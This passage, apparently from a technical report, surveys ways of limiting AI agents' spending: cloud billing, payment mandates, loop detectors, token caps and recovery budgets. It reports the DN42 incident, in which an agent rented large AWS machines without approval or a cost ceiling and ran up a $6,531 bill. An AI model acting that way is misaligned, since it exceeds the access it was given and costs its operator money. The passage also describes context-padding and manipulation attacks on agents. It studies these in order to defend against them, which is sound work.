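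Shutting down a machine may not end all the charges. AWS introduced budgets for AI spending and cost estimates for individual agents at the start of December 2026, but according to Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*, it still charges for disks that no machine is using, saved copies of disks and public internet addresses. AWS charges eight cents per gigabyte per month for one new type of disk, so 300 GB of leftover data costs $24 a month. Deleting the disk ends the charge but could destroy the only copy of the agent's results. Keeping it for three days so that someone can check costs $2.40.

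### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise the techniques that run the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of an agent that tried to join. On May 9, 2026, the agent posted a request on the site where members register their networks. It wrote that its user wanted an index of DN42, and it asked an administrator to handle its registration because its instructions didn't allow it to write code in repositories. The AWS key its user had given it would expire in a week. Members told it to read the registration guide and closed the request.

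The agent later submitted a registration and set up its scanning system on AWS. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent rented five machines, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory, without a cost ceiling or human approval. Lan Tian also describes how members tried to waste the agent's outgoing AWS traffic and trap it in tarpits, which feed an automated reader endless useless text. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours, received a bill for $6,531.30 and asked the community for donations. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

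The five machines probably account for little of the bill. AWS's standard US price for this size is a little over $2 an hour, so five cost about $260 a day. Unless the agent rented more than the reports mention, over $6,000 came from other charges. Outgoing traffic is a likely source of these charges, since AWS bills for it by the gigabyte and members were trying to increase it. If the traffic they caused did add to the bill, the case was partly an attack.

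A rule that allowed only small machines would have blocked the first rental. So would a rule requiring approval for any commitment above $10 a month, since each of these machines costs about $1,550 a month. The scan could still have run under either rule because, according to Cross, a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled it. But even a small server can run up traffic charges, so the agent would also have needed a quota on outgoing data.

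At the average rate of $272 an hour, the agent would have reached a $10 cap on the AWS account in about two minutes. But if the cap had relied on billing data that was three hours old, the bill would have passed $800 before the cap took effect. A token cap could have stopped the agent while leaving its machines on. If the AWS key had expired, the machines would have kept running and the agent could no longer have shut them down.

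A cloud provider's cost estimates can also be too high. *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 some customers' estimated bills jumped from a few cents to billions of dollars. Amazon said the estimates didn't reflect actual usage or charges. A governor that deleted machines whenever the estimate passed a cap would have destroyed these customers' work even though they didn't owe the money.

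### Pricing tool calls and limiting their results

A limit on the number of tool calls controls spending poorly when calls have different prices. Suppose reading a file is free, a web search costs one cent and a company credit report costs $2. Fifty calls could cost from nothing to $100. If the host instead gives the agent $5 and deducts the price before each call, the agent can make 500 searches or buy two reports. An agent that needs three reports can't finish, but the host can tell it that before it buys the first one.

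The price of a tool call has to cover everything the call triggers. In the earlier retry example, ten tool calls produced 90 requests to the outside service. At one cent per request, they cost 90 cents, but a governor that counted only the model's calls would record ten calls.

Limiting the size of tool results also saves tokens. The 20,000-token result in the earlier example added $2.82 to the bill. If the host had passed on only the first 2,000 tokens, the result would have added 28 cents. The host can save the rest to a file for the model to search, in case the cut removed something the task needs. The host still has to limit the size of the download, or a large enough result will fill the disk.

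Time limits on paid tools are less reliable than size limits because they may stop the host from waiting without stopping the job. For example, if a supplier keeps working on a video after the host has given up, it may still charge for it. The host should count the full price as spent until the supplier confirms that it has cancelled the job.

### Memory and processor time in the sandbox

Linux control groups can cap the memory and processor time of a whole sandbox, but a single memory limit suits coding agents poorly because their memory use changes sharply. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured Claude Code on 144 runs of software engineering tasks, 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash. The agent program itself used about 185 MB. When it ran tests or installed packages, memory use typically rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB, then fell back within seconds.

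In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. A limit near the average would have killed the run during a legitimate test. Setting the limit at the peak would have avoided this, but over 90% of the reserved memory would have been idle most of the time, and a 128 GB machine could hold only about 32 such agents.

Killing a run wastes time and work even if the host restarts it. Starting the sandbox and the agent took 31% to 48% of total task time, and a killed agent also loses its context. The new run may not resemble the old one. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times and got three different solutions, in 402, 222 and 259 seconds.

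AgentCgroup, a control system, puts each command the agent runs in its own control group, within a larger group that covers the whole run, so a test suite can have a higher limit than a file search. The agent can say in advance whether a command will need a lot of memory. If memory runs short, the system slows or freezes low-priority commands before it kills any. If it has to kill a command, it tells the agent how much memory the command used and suggests a smaller job.

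Zheng and colleagues tested AgentCgroup by replaying three recorded patterns of memory use at 50 times their original speed. Together the replays needed about 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB available. Linux killed one of the replays when AgentCgroup was off, but all three finished when it was on, and the high-priority one took only 2.8% longer. Because the recordings were fixed, the test doesn't show whether a live agent would respond to a warning by running a smaller job.

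Processor time is a poor measure of what a sandbox costs. The runs with Haiku lasted 5.8 minutes on average and used about 13% of one processor core, or 46 seconds of processor time. An operator who rents the sandbox by the minute pays for nearly six minutes. A limit on elapsed time would match that bill much more closely, though it would also count the time the agent spends waiting for the model.

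### Permissions and human approval

Cloud permissions can prevent some expensive mistakes without any cost estimate. An operator can give the agent a key that allows only certain machine types, in one region, up to a fixed number. But a job that needs a larger machine than the key allows will fail, even if the operator would have paid for it.

With an approval threshold, a person makes that decision. The threshold should apply to the total since the last approval, because an agent with a $50 limit per purchase could otherwise spend $490 in ten purchases of $49. The request should also show the full commitment. A person might approve a machine at $2 an hour without much thought, but hesitate on seeing that it comes to about $1,460 a month.

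In Zhang's Agent libOS runtime, an approved action must still fit the budget and the agent's permissions, and the runtime checks again that the request is unchanged before carrying it out. A person can approve a request once, be asked each time, or always allow that kind of request. Always allowing it reduces interruptions but removes the approval threshold for those requests.

Waiting for approval can cost money too. If an agent asks a question at midnight while renting a machine for $2 an hour, and the operator answers at 8 a.m., the wait costs $16. The host could shut the machine down in the meantime if the agent's work is saved to disk.

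### Signed mandates for purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user sign limits on what an agent may buy. Google announced it in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for sign-in standards, now develops it. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent that buys two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 while its user is away.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for such a purchase:

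1. The user approves the conditions on a trusted screen that no language model controls. This produces signed "open" mandates, which say what the agent may buy and how it may pay.
2. The agent finds tickets, and the merchant signs an offer with the exact items and price.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that offer and sends them along with the open ones.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment against the user's limits before it releases them. The merchant checks the items.

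Ordinary code has to run these checks, so a hostile web page that manipulates the agent into trying to buy $3,000 tickets can't change the verifier's result. A merchant can also require the user to come back and confirm the purchase, but the delay may cause the agent to miss the tickets.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists limits on the amount of a payment, the total budget, the payees and the number of times an agent may reuse a mandate. The expiry date is optional, but the specification recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish.

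A limit on a single payment doesn't cap total spending if an agent can reuse the mandate. Two ticket purchases of $900 each, for example, both fit within a $1,000 limit. The AP2 specification forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection, but it also describes an agent as "a potential attacker", which might ignore that rule. To enforce a total, a verifier has to keep a record of earlier payments. FARIGATE, a product that checks AP2 mandates, records budget and reuse limits as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them.

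Separate budgets for each payee have a similar problem. With $100 for each of five shops, an agent can spend $500, and a sixth shop raises that to $600. Dakota, a payments company, requires an overall spending limit before a customer can add a payee to a mandate with per-payee budgets.

There is little evidence of how AP2 performs in practice. Lumar, which tracks standards for agents, had found only early pilots by late July 2026 and no verified production use by outside companies.

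### Small payments through x402

x402 is a protocol for paying per request, often fractions of a cent, usually in digital currency. When an agent asks for a paid resource, the seller's server replies with a price and an address. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent sends the request again with the signature attached.

x402's *Payment Schemes* describes three ways to charge. Under "exact", the buyer authorises the advertised price. Under "upto", the buyer authorises a maximum for one request, and the seller charges for actual usage. "Batch-settlement" collects many small authorisations in a reusable payment channel. An example authorisation from PayAI, which processes x402 payments, covers one cent, names one recipient and is valid for 65 seconds.

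These limits apply to individual payments, so a tool that keeps an agent in a loop could collect one cent 50,000 times, or $500, without exceeding any of them. Under "upto", the seller meters usage, and its server passes on the amount it has calculated, according to Polygon, whose payment network supports the scheme. The signed maximum works like a reservation in a token ledger, but a dishonest seller could charge all of it every time.

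Implementations of "upto" also differ. *Sign once, settle many times with x402*, by Verges, describes a version from the software company thirdweb in which a user signs once to authorise $1 and the seller can then charge one cent 100 times. A host that assumed the signature covered a single request would not realise that it had approved repeated charges.

| Control | Amount | Payee | Time | What it leaves open |
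|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid wallet | The balance, if it doesn't refill | Usually anyone | Until the balance runs out | What the agent buys |
| Single-use card | One charge up to a set limit | Sometimes one merchant | Until used or expired | Any later payments the user owes |
| AP2 open mandate | A range, with an optional total | Optional list | Optional expiry | Reuse, unless a verifier keeps track |
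| x402 "exact" | One stated price | One address | A short window | The number of payments |
| x402 "upto" | A maximum for one request | The seller | A deadline | Whether the usage figure is true |

A single-use card would make a subscription's second payment fail, but it wouldn't cancel the subscription. The user might still owe the money, so the governor has to record the contract and cancel it.

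### Wallets that refill themselves

A prepaid wallet is the simplest way to cap the total of many small payments, since an agent can't spend more than the balance. Automatic top-up removes that cap. If a wallet starts with W dollars and adds R dollars each time it is empty, the agent can spend W + nR dollars after n refills, and only the card that funds the wallet limits n.

Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, had a wallet for AI coding that refilled by $1,000 at a time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Jenkins was out at dinner when he saw on a usage dashboard that a weekend's coding had cost $1,000. Many Maxio employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but Jenkins had no limit. He blamed much of the waste on the choice of model and on conversations that drifted, and the agent's own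 mistakes often used up the money.

Switching off the refill would restore the cap, but the agent would stop mid-task whenever the balance ran out. An operator could instead allow one automatic refill and require approval for the next. With a $1,000 balance and a $1,000 refill, an unattended agent could spend at most $2,000 before someone had to decide whether the work justified spending more.

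## Detecting loops and runs that make no progress

A cap limits how much a stuck run can cost, but the operator pays nearly the full amount unless something stops the run earlier. Suppose the agent in the earlier example has a $10 limit and stops making progress after call 15, when it has cost 86 cents. It would make another 40 calls and bring the bill to $9.74. A detector that stopped it after call 20 would keep the bill to $1.44.

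No detector can always tell whether a run will finish, because the halting problem is undecidable, so detectors look for signs of trouble and are sometimes wrong. *BAGEN* (2026) calls stopping a run that would have succeeded a "false abort", and failing to stop one that ends in failure a "false continue". It tests a simple detector that ends the run as soon as the model predicts that the task is impossible. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If 100 runs cost $1 each and 40 of them fail, the detector saves $11 to $26 but prevents about two to four tasks from being finished, so it loses money overall if a finished task is worth $20.

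*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trains a separate predictor to stop coding-agent runs that are likely to fail, set so that it wrongly stops about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. It saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens, depending on the model. For the model with the 20.4% saving, a control that used only the run's length so far saved 11.4%. Failed runs tend to be long, so a simple length limit can achieve more than half of the saving.

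### Finding unbounded loops before deployment

Some loops are visible in an agent's source code. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions or adding to stored data, with no effective limit. In a feedback path, the result of one action leads the program to take another. This definition includes loops that end only when the model stops calling tools, because nothing guarantees that the model will stop.

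The scanner IAL-Scan first translates Python code written for eight agent frameworks into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, loops and limits. It then builds a graph of which actions can lead to which others, including steps the framework carries out automatically. Finally, it searches the graph for cycles that reach a costly action and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. For example, a cap on one agent's turns wouldn't cover a hand-off loop between two agents.

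Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 public projects and found 340 possible loops in 264 of them. A language model filtered these down to 74 reports. Two researchers read the code and confirmed 68 of the reports (91.9%) as failures, in 47 projects. In the other six cases, the code had an effective limit that the scanner missed, for instance because it was a framework default.

The most common failures were retries without a limit (17), unlimited tool use (16) and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14). One of the unlimited retries was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint for developers. When the model gave an empty reply, the code added a request for a real answer to the context and called the model again, with no limit on the number of repeats.

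The reviewers confirmed that the code had no effective limit, but not that any of these agents had ever run out of control. The count of 47 projects is also a minimum. Two other methods found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, but the researchers compared the methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a possible loop, so they couldn't find failures it had missed in other projects.

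The language-model filter was inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same candidates. It saves a lot of work in a survey of thousands of projects, but a developer checking one project could skip it, because the 264 projects averaged only 1.3 candidates each, few enough to read by hand.

This kind of scan can't determine whether a limit is low enough. An agent with a limit of 200 calls would pass even if its tasks normally take ten. The scan also assumes that tools aren't malicious, and it doesn't cover runs that make no progress for reasons that don't appear in the code. Those runs have to be caught while the agent is running.

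### Identical calls and repeated errors

The easiest sign of a loop to check at run time is a repeated tool call with the same arguments. The host computes a short fingerprint of each call and compares it with those of recent calls. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps the last 20 fingerprints and catches a stuck loop within three repetitions. Its developers added this check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a non-existent file. The existing step limits took much longer to take effect.

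Polling a slow job looks like a stuck loop. An agent that checks a two-hour build every minute makes 120 identical calls. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a detector that warns after ten repeats and blocks the call after 20 if the results are also identical. It would interrupt this agent after about 20 minutes if the build system always returned "pending", but not if it reported a rising percentage. OpenClaw also documents a version of the guard that ignores results and ends the turn at the 20th identical call, which would stop the agent in both cases. PraisonAI's *doom loop detection* uses a status check that returns "pending" ten times as its example of no progress.

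Exempting status checks would let an agent wait forever for a job that had crashed. A better option is a tool that waits for the job and returns when it finishes or a deadline passes, which takes one call. Without such a tool, the host can double the gap between checks, so that seven checks cover just over two hours. With the 300,000-token context from the earlier polling example, 120 cached checks cost $10.80, while seven checks cost $6.30 even if the longer gaps make the cache expire. However, the agent might learn up to an hour late that the build had finished.

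Exact matching misses many loops. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* lists loops with changing inputs among the cases it misses. OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* also checks for two actions that alternate with the same results for six or more cycles, which would catch some hand-offs between tools.

Detectors usually allow fewer repeats of a failed call than of a successful one. OpenHands flags an action after three errors. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Git command that fails once and works on the second try, which this limit allows. But an agent could make three quick attempts while a server is down for a minute, and the detector would flag a run that only needed to wait.

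The way the host counts repeated calls affects how often it mistakes useful work for a loop. Programmers normally edit the code, run the tests, and repeat until they pass. A host that counts repeats among the last 20 calls could raise an alarm after three failed test runs, even though the work is useful, while one that counts only consecutive identical calls restarts its count after each edit. The agents in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) use consecutive counts and two stages. The host reminds the model after five identical calls and ends the run after eight identical failures, so a false alarm at the first stage adds only one message.

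The gateway that Chen and colleagues designed for reserving tokens also checks for identical calls, repeated errors and lack of progress. They tested it by adding up to four fake timeouts to each task. With four timeouts, an agent using Qwen consumed 207,200 tokens with their full system and 218,300 without it, a saving of only 5.1%. But the attack was mild, adding only about 39,000 tokens to the unprotected agent's normal use, so there was little to save.

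When their system detects a problem, it can either end the run or resume the interrupted work using a separate, limited reserve of tokens. Across all levels of this attack, agents completed 55% of tasks with the reserve and 31% without it, which means many of the interrupted tasks were worth continuing.

### Runs that change nothing

An agent can make a different call every time and still make no progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests intervening when the agent's state hasn't changed for a set number of steps. Chen and colleagues check the outside application's records, such as whether an order exists, because an agent or a hostile tool can report progress that never happened. But an agent that reads 30 files before making its first edit also changes nothing while it reads, so a limit of 20 steps without a change would stop it before it could make that edit.

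Comparing the results of calls can help, since an agent that is learning something should get new information. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tested this on 1,575 recorded runs of a stock-market assistant. In 57 of them, the agent either hit its step limit in a loop or kept regenerating information it already had. The counts below follow from the accuracy figures they report:

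| What the detector looks for | Bad runs found, out of 57 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences of actions | 50 | About 115 |
| Similar results | 52 | 267 |
| Both | 49 | About 30 |

Many of the false alarms for similar results involved share prices. The comparison method, designed for text, treated two different companies' long price lists as nearly the same.

The combined detector wrongly flagged only 2% of the healthy runs, but healthy runs outnumbered bad ones by so much that nearly four in ten of its alarms were false. It would probably do worse on another application, because George and colleagues chose its thresholds using the same runs they used to measure its accuracy.

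In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), when a simple rule flags a coding agent, a language model reads a summary of the agent's last 24 actions and judges whether it is stuck. The model is instructed to treat the agent as not stuck if there is any sign of progress, such as a change in which tests fail. The extra model call costs money, but the host makes it only after the rule flags a run.

### Four limits and the growth rule

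A sudden increase in the size of the context can reveal a padded tool result before the agent has repeated anything. An agent that opens a long log file to find an error causes the same increase. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine a check on growth with three other limits, all of which the host applies before the next model call. They tested three settings:

| Limit | Strict | Middle | Relaxed |
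|---|---|---|---|
| Context size, tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Context size, tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Context growth, tokens (A) | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Context growth, multiple of first call (R) | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive tool turns | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Total spend | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

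The growth rule compares each call's input with that of the call before. If pₜ is the number of input tokens in call t, and the growth is Δ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁, the host stops the run when

Δ > A, or both Δ > R·p₁ and Δ > 2,000

At the middle setting, the rule stops a run when the context grows at once by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first call. If the first call has 1,000 tokens, the run stops when the context grows by more than 3,000 tokens at once. If the first call has 5,000 tokens, the 10,000-token condition applies first, because three times the first call is 15,000.

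That makes the rule much less sensitive for an agent with long instructions. The attack sessions that Zhang and colleagues recorded began with very short inputs, so the rule may have caught them earlier than it would catch the same attacks on a typical working agent.

### Replay tests and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues applied the limits to recordings of 41 multi-turn attacks. The limits stopped all 41 at each of the three settings. At the middle setting, they stopped one simple padding attack at the second turn, after it had cost 2.2 cents. Without the growth rule, the same attack cost 15.1 cents before another limit stopped it.

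Stopping every recorded attack is a weak test by itself, because any low enough limit would do it. The middle setting's limit on tool turns also cut off legitimate long tasks. Replays don't test whether a host can apply the limits in time, but in 25 live attack sessions, the host stopped 23 before the next model call, and the provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

To measure false alarms, Zhang and colleagues ran 210 harmless scenarios on each of five combinations of model and provider. The growth rule at its middle setting fired in 2 of the 1,050 runs (0.19%). In both, the first call was unusually small, so ordinary growth looked large by comparison. Treating very small first calls as somewhat larger removed both false alarms, but the rule then acted after an average of 5.1% of an attack's cost had built up, compared with 4.1% before. Because they made this adjustment after seeing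 the errors, the lack of false alarms is less convincing than the same result on new runs would be.

They also tried a fixed context limit of 20,000 tokens. It raised no false alarms and stopped all six attacks in the comparison, but only after 26.1% of an attack's cost had accrued, compared with 5.1% for the adjusted growth rule.

The harmless runs averaged only about three turns, so they provide little evidence about false alarms in longer work. The ordinary ten-call run in the earlier example would exceed the 20,000-token ceiling at its ninth call. The growth rule would let it finish, because the run's context grows by only 2,000 tokens per call.

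Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. At a rate of 0.19%, an operator with 10,000 harmless runs a day would see about 19 false alarms. If there were also one attack a day, only one alarm in 20 would be real. Pausing a run for a second check, as *TokenEconomizer* does, would then waste much less work than ending it immediately.

An attacker who adapts to a detector can delay detection. The total-spend limit then determines the loss, which was about $0.10 in the tests. An operator whose legitimate tasks need a $10 limit could lose up to $10.

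## What hard caps do to task completion

A hard cap stops a run when it reaches its spending limit, whether or not the spending was useful. A low cap can cut off legitimate work or make it easier for an attacker to do so, while a high cap lets a stuck run waste more money.

### How much honest runs vary in cost

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software faults. The most expensive fault used about seven million more tokens on average than the cheapest. When one model worked on the same fault repeatedly, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, although some runs on the same fault differed by a factor of 30.

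A single cap for all coding tasks will therefore be too high for some and too low for others, and it is hard to sort the tasks in advance. About 7% of the faults that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average fault they expected to take over an hour. The models' own forecasts were little better, with a correlation with actual use of at most 0.39, and every model underestimated its token use.

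A trial run makes cost predictions more accurate. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3 on five coding tasks 2,700 times in total, varying the task description and the amount of reasoning. Cost predictions based only on the other tasks were typically wrong by 161%. One trial run costing 11 cents reduced the typical error to 36%, and multiplying the prediction by 1.9 was enough to cover the average cost in 90% of the set-ups. Ten trials lowered that multiplier only to 1.7.

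A trial that predicts a cost of $2 suggests a cap of at least $3.80. In practice the cap should be somewhat higher, because individual runs typically vary around the average by a factor of 1.34. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that agents often fail.

Operators need to repeat the trial when they change the set-up. Cutting a full task description to a short user story raised costs by 30% on average and by 115% on one task. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a 2.5-fold difference in the cost of a finished feature between agent programs that used the same model.

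### When another dollar is worth spending

Knowing what runs cost doesn't settle where to stop them, which also depends on the value of the result. Let V be the value of a finished task in dollars, and let h be the chance of finishing per extra dollar. The run should continue while

h · V > 1

Suppose a finished task is worth $10. Normally, 80% of tasks cost $1 to finish, 15% cost $4 and 5% never finish. Under an attack, the shares are 60%, 10% and 30%. The table gives the average value of finished work minus spending per task.

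| Cap | Normal: finished | Normal: average cost | Normal: net value | Attack: finished | Attack: average cost | Attack: net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 80% | $1.00 | $7.00 | 60% | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 95% | $1.60 | $7.90 | 70% | $2.20 | $4.80 |
| $20 | 95% | $2.40 | $7.10 | 70% | $7.00 | $0.00 |

Of every 20 normal runs still unfinished at $1, 15 will finish if the operator spends up to $3 more on each. If a finished task is worth $10, that 75% chance is worth $7.50, so each extra dollar buys $2.50 of expected value. Under attack, only 10 of every 40 unfinished runs will finish, so each extra dollar buys only 83 cents and the operator should stop. The calculation has to cover the whole $3 because no run finishes between $1 and $4. An operator who considered only the next dollar would always stop normal runs too early.

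The lower cap is better only if the operator knows that an attack is likely. If the operator can't tell which runs are under attack, the $4 cap gives the higher average unless more than about 82% of them are. But if a finished task is worth more than $12, the $4 cap is better even when every run is under attack.

The rule needs a small change when an unfinished run already has something to show. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies a classic problem in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and must decide when to stop. If another attempt costs c and produces a result worth v, the threshold τ is the value at which the expected improvement equals the cost:

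E[max(0, v − τ)] = c

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and has a 20% chance of producing a result worth $10, and is otherwise worthless. Another attempt is then worth paying for only if the current draft is worth less than $5. It would gain $1.20 on average over a $4 draft, but only 80 cents over a $6 draft.

In practice, operators don't know these chances exactly, so they use a signal such as a failed test. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) describes a rule that starts with a method that uses few resources and uses more only if the answer fails a test. It solved 35 of 48 programming tasks, as many as a large fixed budget did, with 44% fewer tokens. On five other families of tasks, however, it used about 5% more resources than a medium-sized fixed budget did.

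### Experiments with fixed caps

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) measured how a cap affects success by running the same tasks with and without one. Cost records from ordinary use can't isolate this effect, because hard tasks both cost more and fail more often. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, to repair short faulty programs. In the main comparison, with four runs on each of 136 programs, a cap that allowed about two attempts cut the success rate from 73.5% to 53.5%.

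The cap also reduced average use from 10,088 tokens to 630, so each successful repair took about a twelfth as many tokens. Each additional repair made without the cap took about 47,000 tokens. At the illustrative prices used earlier, those tokens would cost between 14 cents, if all were input, and 71 cents, if all were output. Under the stopping rule, the cap was too low for anyone who valued a repair at more than that cost.

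A cap between these extremes, perhaps 10,000 tokens, might have avoided much of the waste and stopped few successful runs, but Nabi and colleagues didn't test one of that size. A quarter of the "uncapped" runs reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens and probably used around nine tenths of the tokens, so most successful repairs must have used few. In a smaller set of 18 programs, success rose from 63% with a budget for one attempt to 71% with two and 82% with four.

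Step limits can reduce task completion even more. Zhang and colleagues tested their middle setting, which allows five tool turns in a row, on 60 runs of legitimate workflows that needed 8 to 12 steps. It stopped all 60 at the sixth turn. They then made the limit depend on how fast the retained context was growing. The revised limit interrupted none of the 60 runs, but they had designed it around those same workflows, and their $0.10 spending cap still stopped seven. Their full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

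### Releasing money after verified progress

Zhang and colleagues also tested a budget that grows as the work advances. Each of 24 workflows had ten milestones that the host could check itself. One policy kept a fixed cap of $0.10. The other started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, when the agent still had to give its final answer. A claim of progress by the model or a tool could not raise the cap.

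| | Fixed cap | Progress-based budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Runs stopped by the cap before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per run | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Cost per completed task | $0.183 | $0.123 |

The extra money was well spent, but the experiment doesn't show that the milestones were responsible. The progress-based policy could spend 60% more, and the experiment didn't compare it with a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have done just as well on these harmless workflows. Milestones should help when a run gets stuck, because the run would stop at $0.10 instead of $0.16.

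The experiment was also small and used only one model, Mistral Small 4. Test order affected the results too. Agents under the fixed cap completed 4 of 12 tasks when it was tested first and 9 of 12 when it was tested second, probably because the provider had cached some of the text by then and charged less for it. Agents under the progress-based policy completed 11 of 12 in either position. A modest fall in price therefore removed most of the gap between the two policies, as expected with a cap so close to the cost of the job.

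A hostile tool could still let an agent pass real milestones while making it waste money between them. The highest release limits the damage, so the operator has to set that amount as carefully as any other cap.

### Budgets calibrated on normal runs

Bounded Autonomy, the system in which Chen and colleagues introduced their reservation ledger, divides a task into steps and gives each step its own budget. They tested it on customer-service tasks such as changing flights and handling retail orders.

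The budget for a step has to cover reservations as well as actual use. Suppose a step makes two calls, each of which reserves 35,000 tokens but uses only 20,000. The step uses 40,000 tokens in total, but a budget below 55,000 would stop it before the second call, when it has already used 20,000 and needs to reserve another 35,000.

Chen and colleagues calculate this figure for every step of their recorded normal runs and take the highest value from each task. They set the budget at the 95th percentile of those values, correct it using tasks they left out of the calculation, and add 2%. A step that starts with an unusually large request gets a larger budget. Each step receives its budget only once.

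This method needs a record of past tasks, and with the settings used, its correction requires at least 19. One of the five areas had only three training tasks, too few for the method as described, although that area supplied only three of the 127 test tasks.

The table compares agents using Qwen with and without Bounded Autonomy. Both versions divided the tasks into the same steps.

| Condition | Tokens per task without it | Tokens per task with it | Change in tokens | Change in success, percentage points |
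|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | +0.2% | 0 |
| Largest oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −76.9% | −3 |
| Heaviest repeated context padding | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | −14 |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | +5 |

Normal performance barely changed on average, but success rose by ten points on airline tasks and fell by five on retail tasks. With DeepSeek as the model, overall success rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%.

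Bounded Autonomy saved the most tokens when a single huge result would otherwise have stayed in the context. Under the heaviest context padding, success fell from 57% without the governor to 43% with it. The governor reduced average token use there, but not the tokens used per completed task, which were about 482,000 without it and 495,000 with it (average use divided by the success rate).

### A reserve that doesn't refill

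When Bounded Autonomy interrupts a step, it can try to finish the work with a recovery pool set aside from the run's total budget. The pool holds 10% of that budget, so a run with 500,000 tokens has 450,000 for ordinary work and 50,000 for recovery. All steps share the pool and a maximum of three recovery attempts. If each interruption added tokens to the budget, an attacker could raise it by repeatedly causing interruptions.

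Before a recovery attempt, the host checks what has already happened outside the system so the agent doesn't issue the same refund twice. The host then builds a new context from verified facts and leaves out content it has isolated as suspect, which removes much of the padding that made the original run expensive.

| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Share of the pool used |
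|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated context padding | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| Oversized tool results | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

These figures average all levels of each attack. The gains of 24 to 41 points are large partly because the governor without recovery completed so few tasks. An agent with no governor still completed 57% of tasks under the heaviest context padding, compared with the 21% average for the governor without recovery. In these tests, stopping the run reduced completion more than the attack itself did, and the reserve restored most of that loss.

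### When the host can't verify progress

Milestone budgets and Bounded Autonomy both depend on facts that ordinary software can check, such as whether an order exists. Open-ended research has few such facts. A host can verify that an agent has opened 30 sources or written 2,000 words, but neither shows that the report has improved. A hostile website could supply new pages indefinitely, so if the budget grew with the number of sources, the attacker could keep raising it.

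The agent's own judgement is a weak substitute. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents often keep querying a source after judging its results useless. A separate model could review the work, but it would have to read much of the same material and might accept the same false claims.

A reviewer can decide whether to spend more on a partial report, but a five-minute check by someone earning $60 an hour costs $5. That is sensible before releasing another $100 but wasteful before releasing $3. For small research tasks, a fixed cap and a usable partial report are probably the best an operator can do.

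### Starting again instead of continuing

Sometimes the best use of the remaining money is a fresh attempt. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) explains that restarts often help when running times are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs take far longer than the rest. In 1993 Luby and colleagues found a restart schedule for programs whose running time depends on chance, and it needs no knowledge of the running times. It mixes many short attempts with occasional longer ones (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on), and its expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible schedule's.

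In the $10 example, suppose that bad luck alone explains why 20% of runs don't finish at $1. A second attempt then has an 80% chance of finishing. Allowing two attempts at $1 each completes 96% of tasks at an average cost of $1.20, for a net value of $8.40, compared with $7.90 from the $4 cap. But if those 20% of tasks are harder, a second $1 attempt fails as well, and the net value drops to $6.80.

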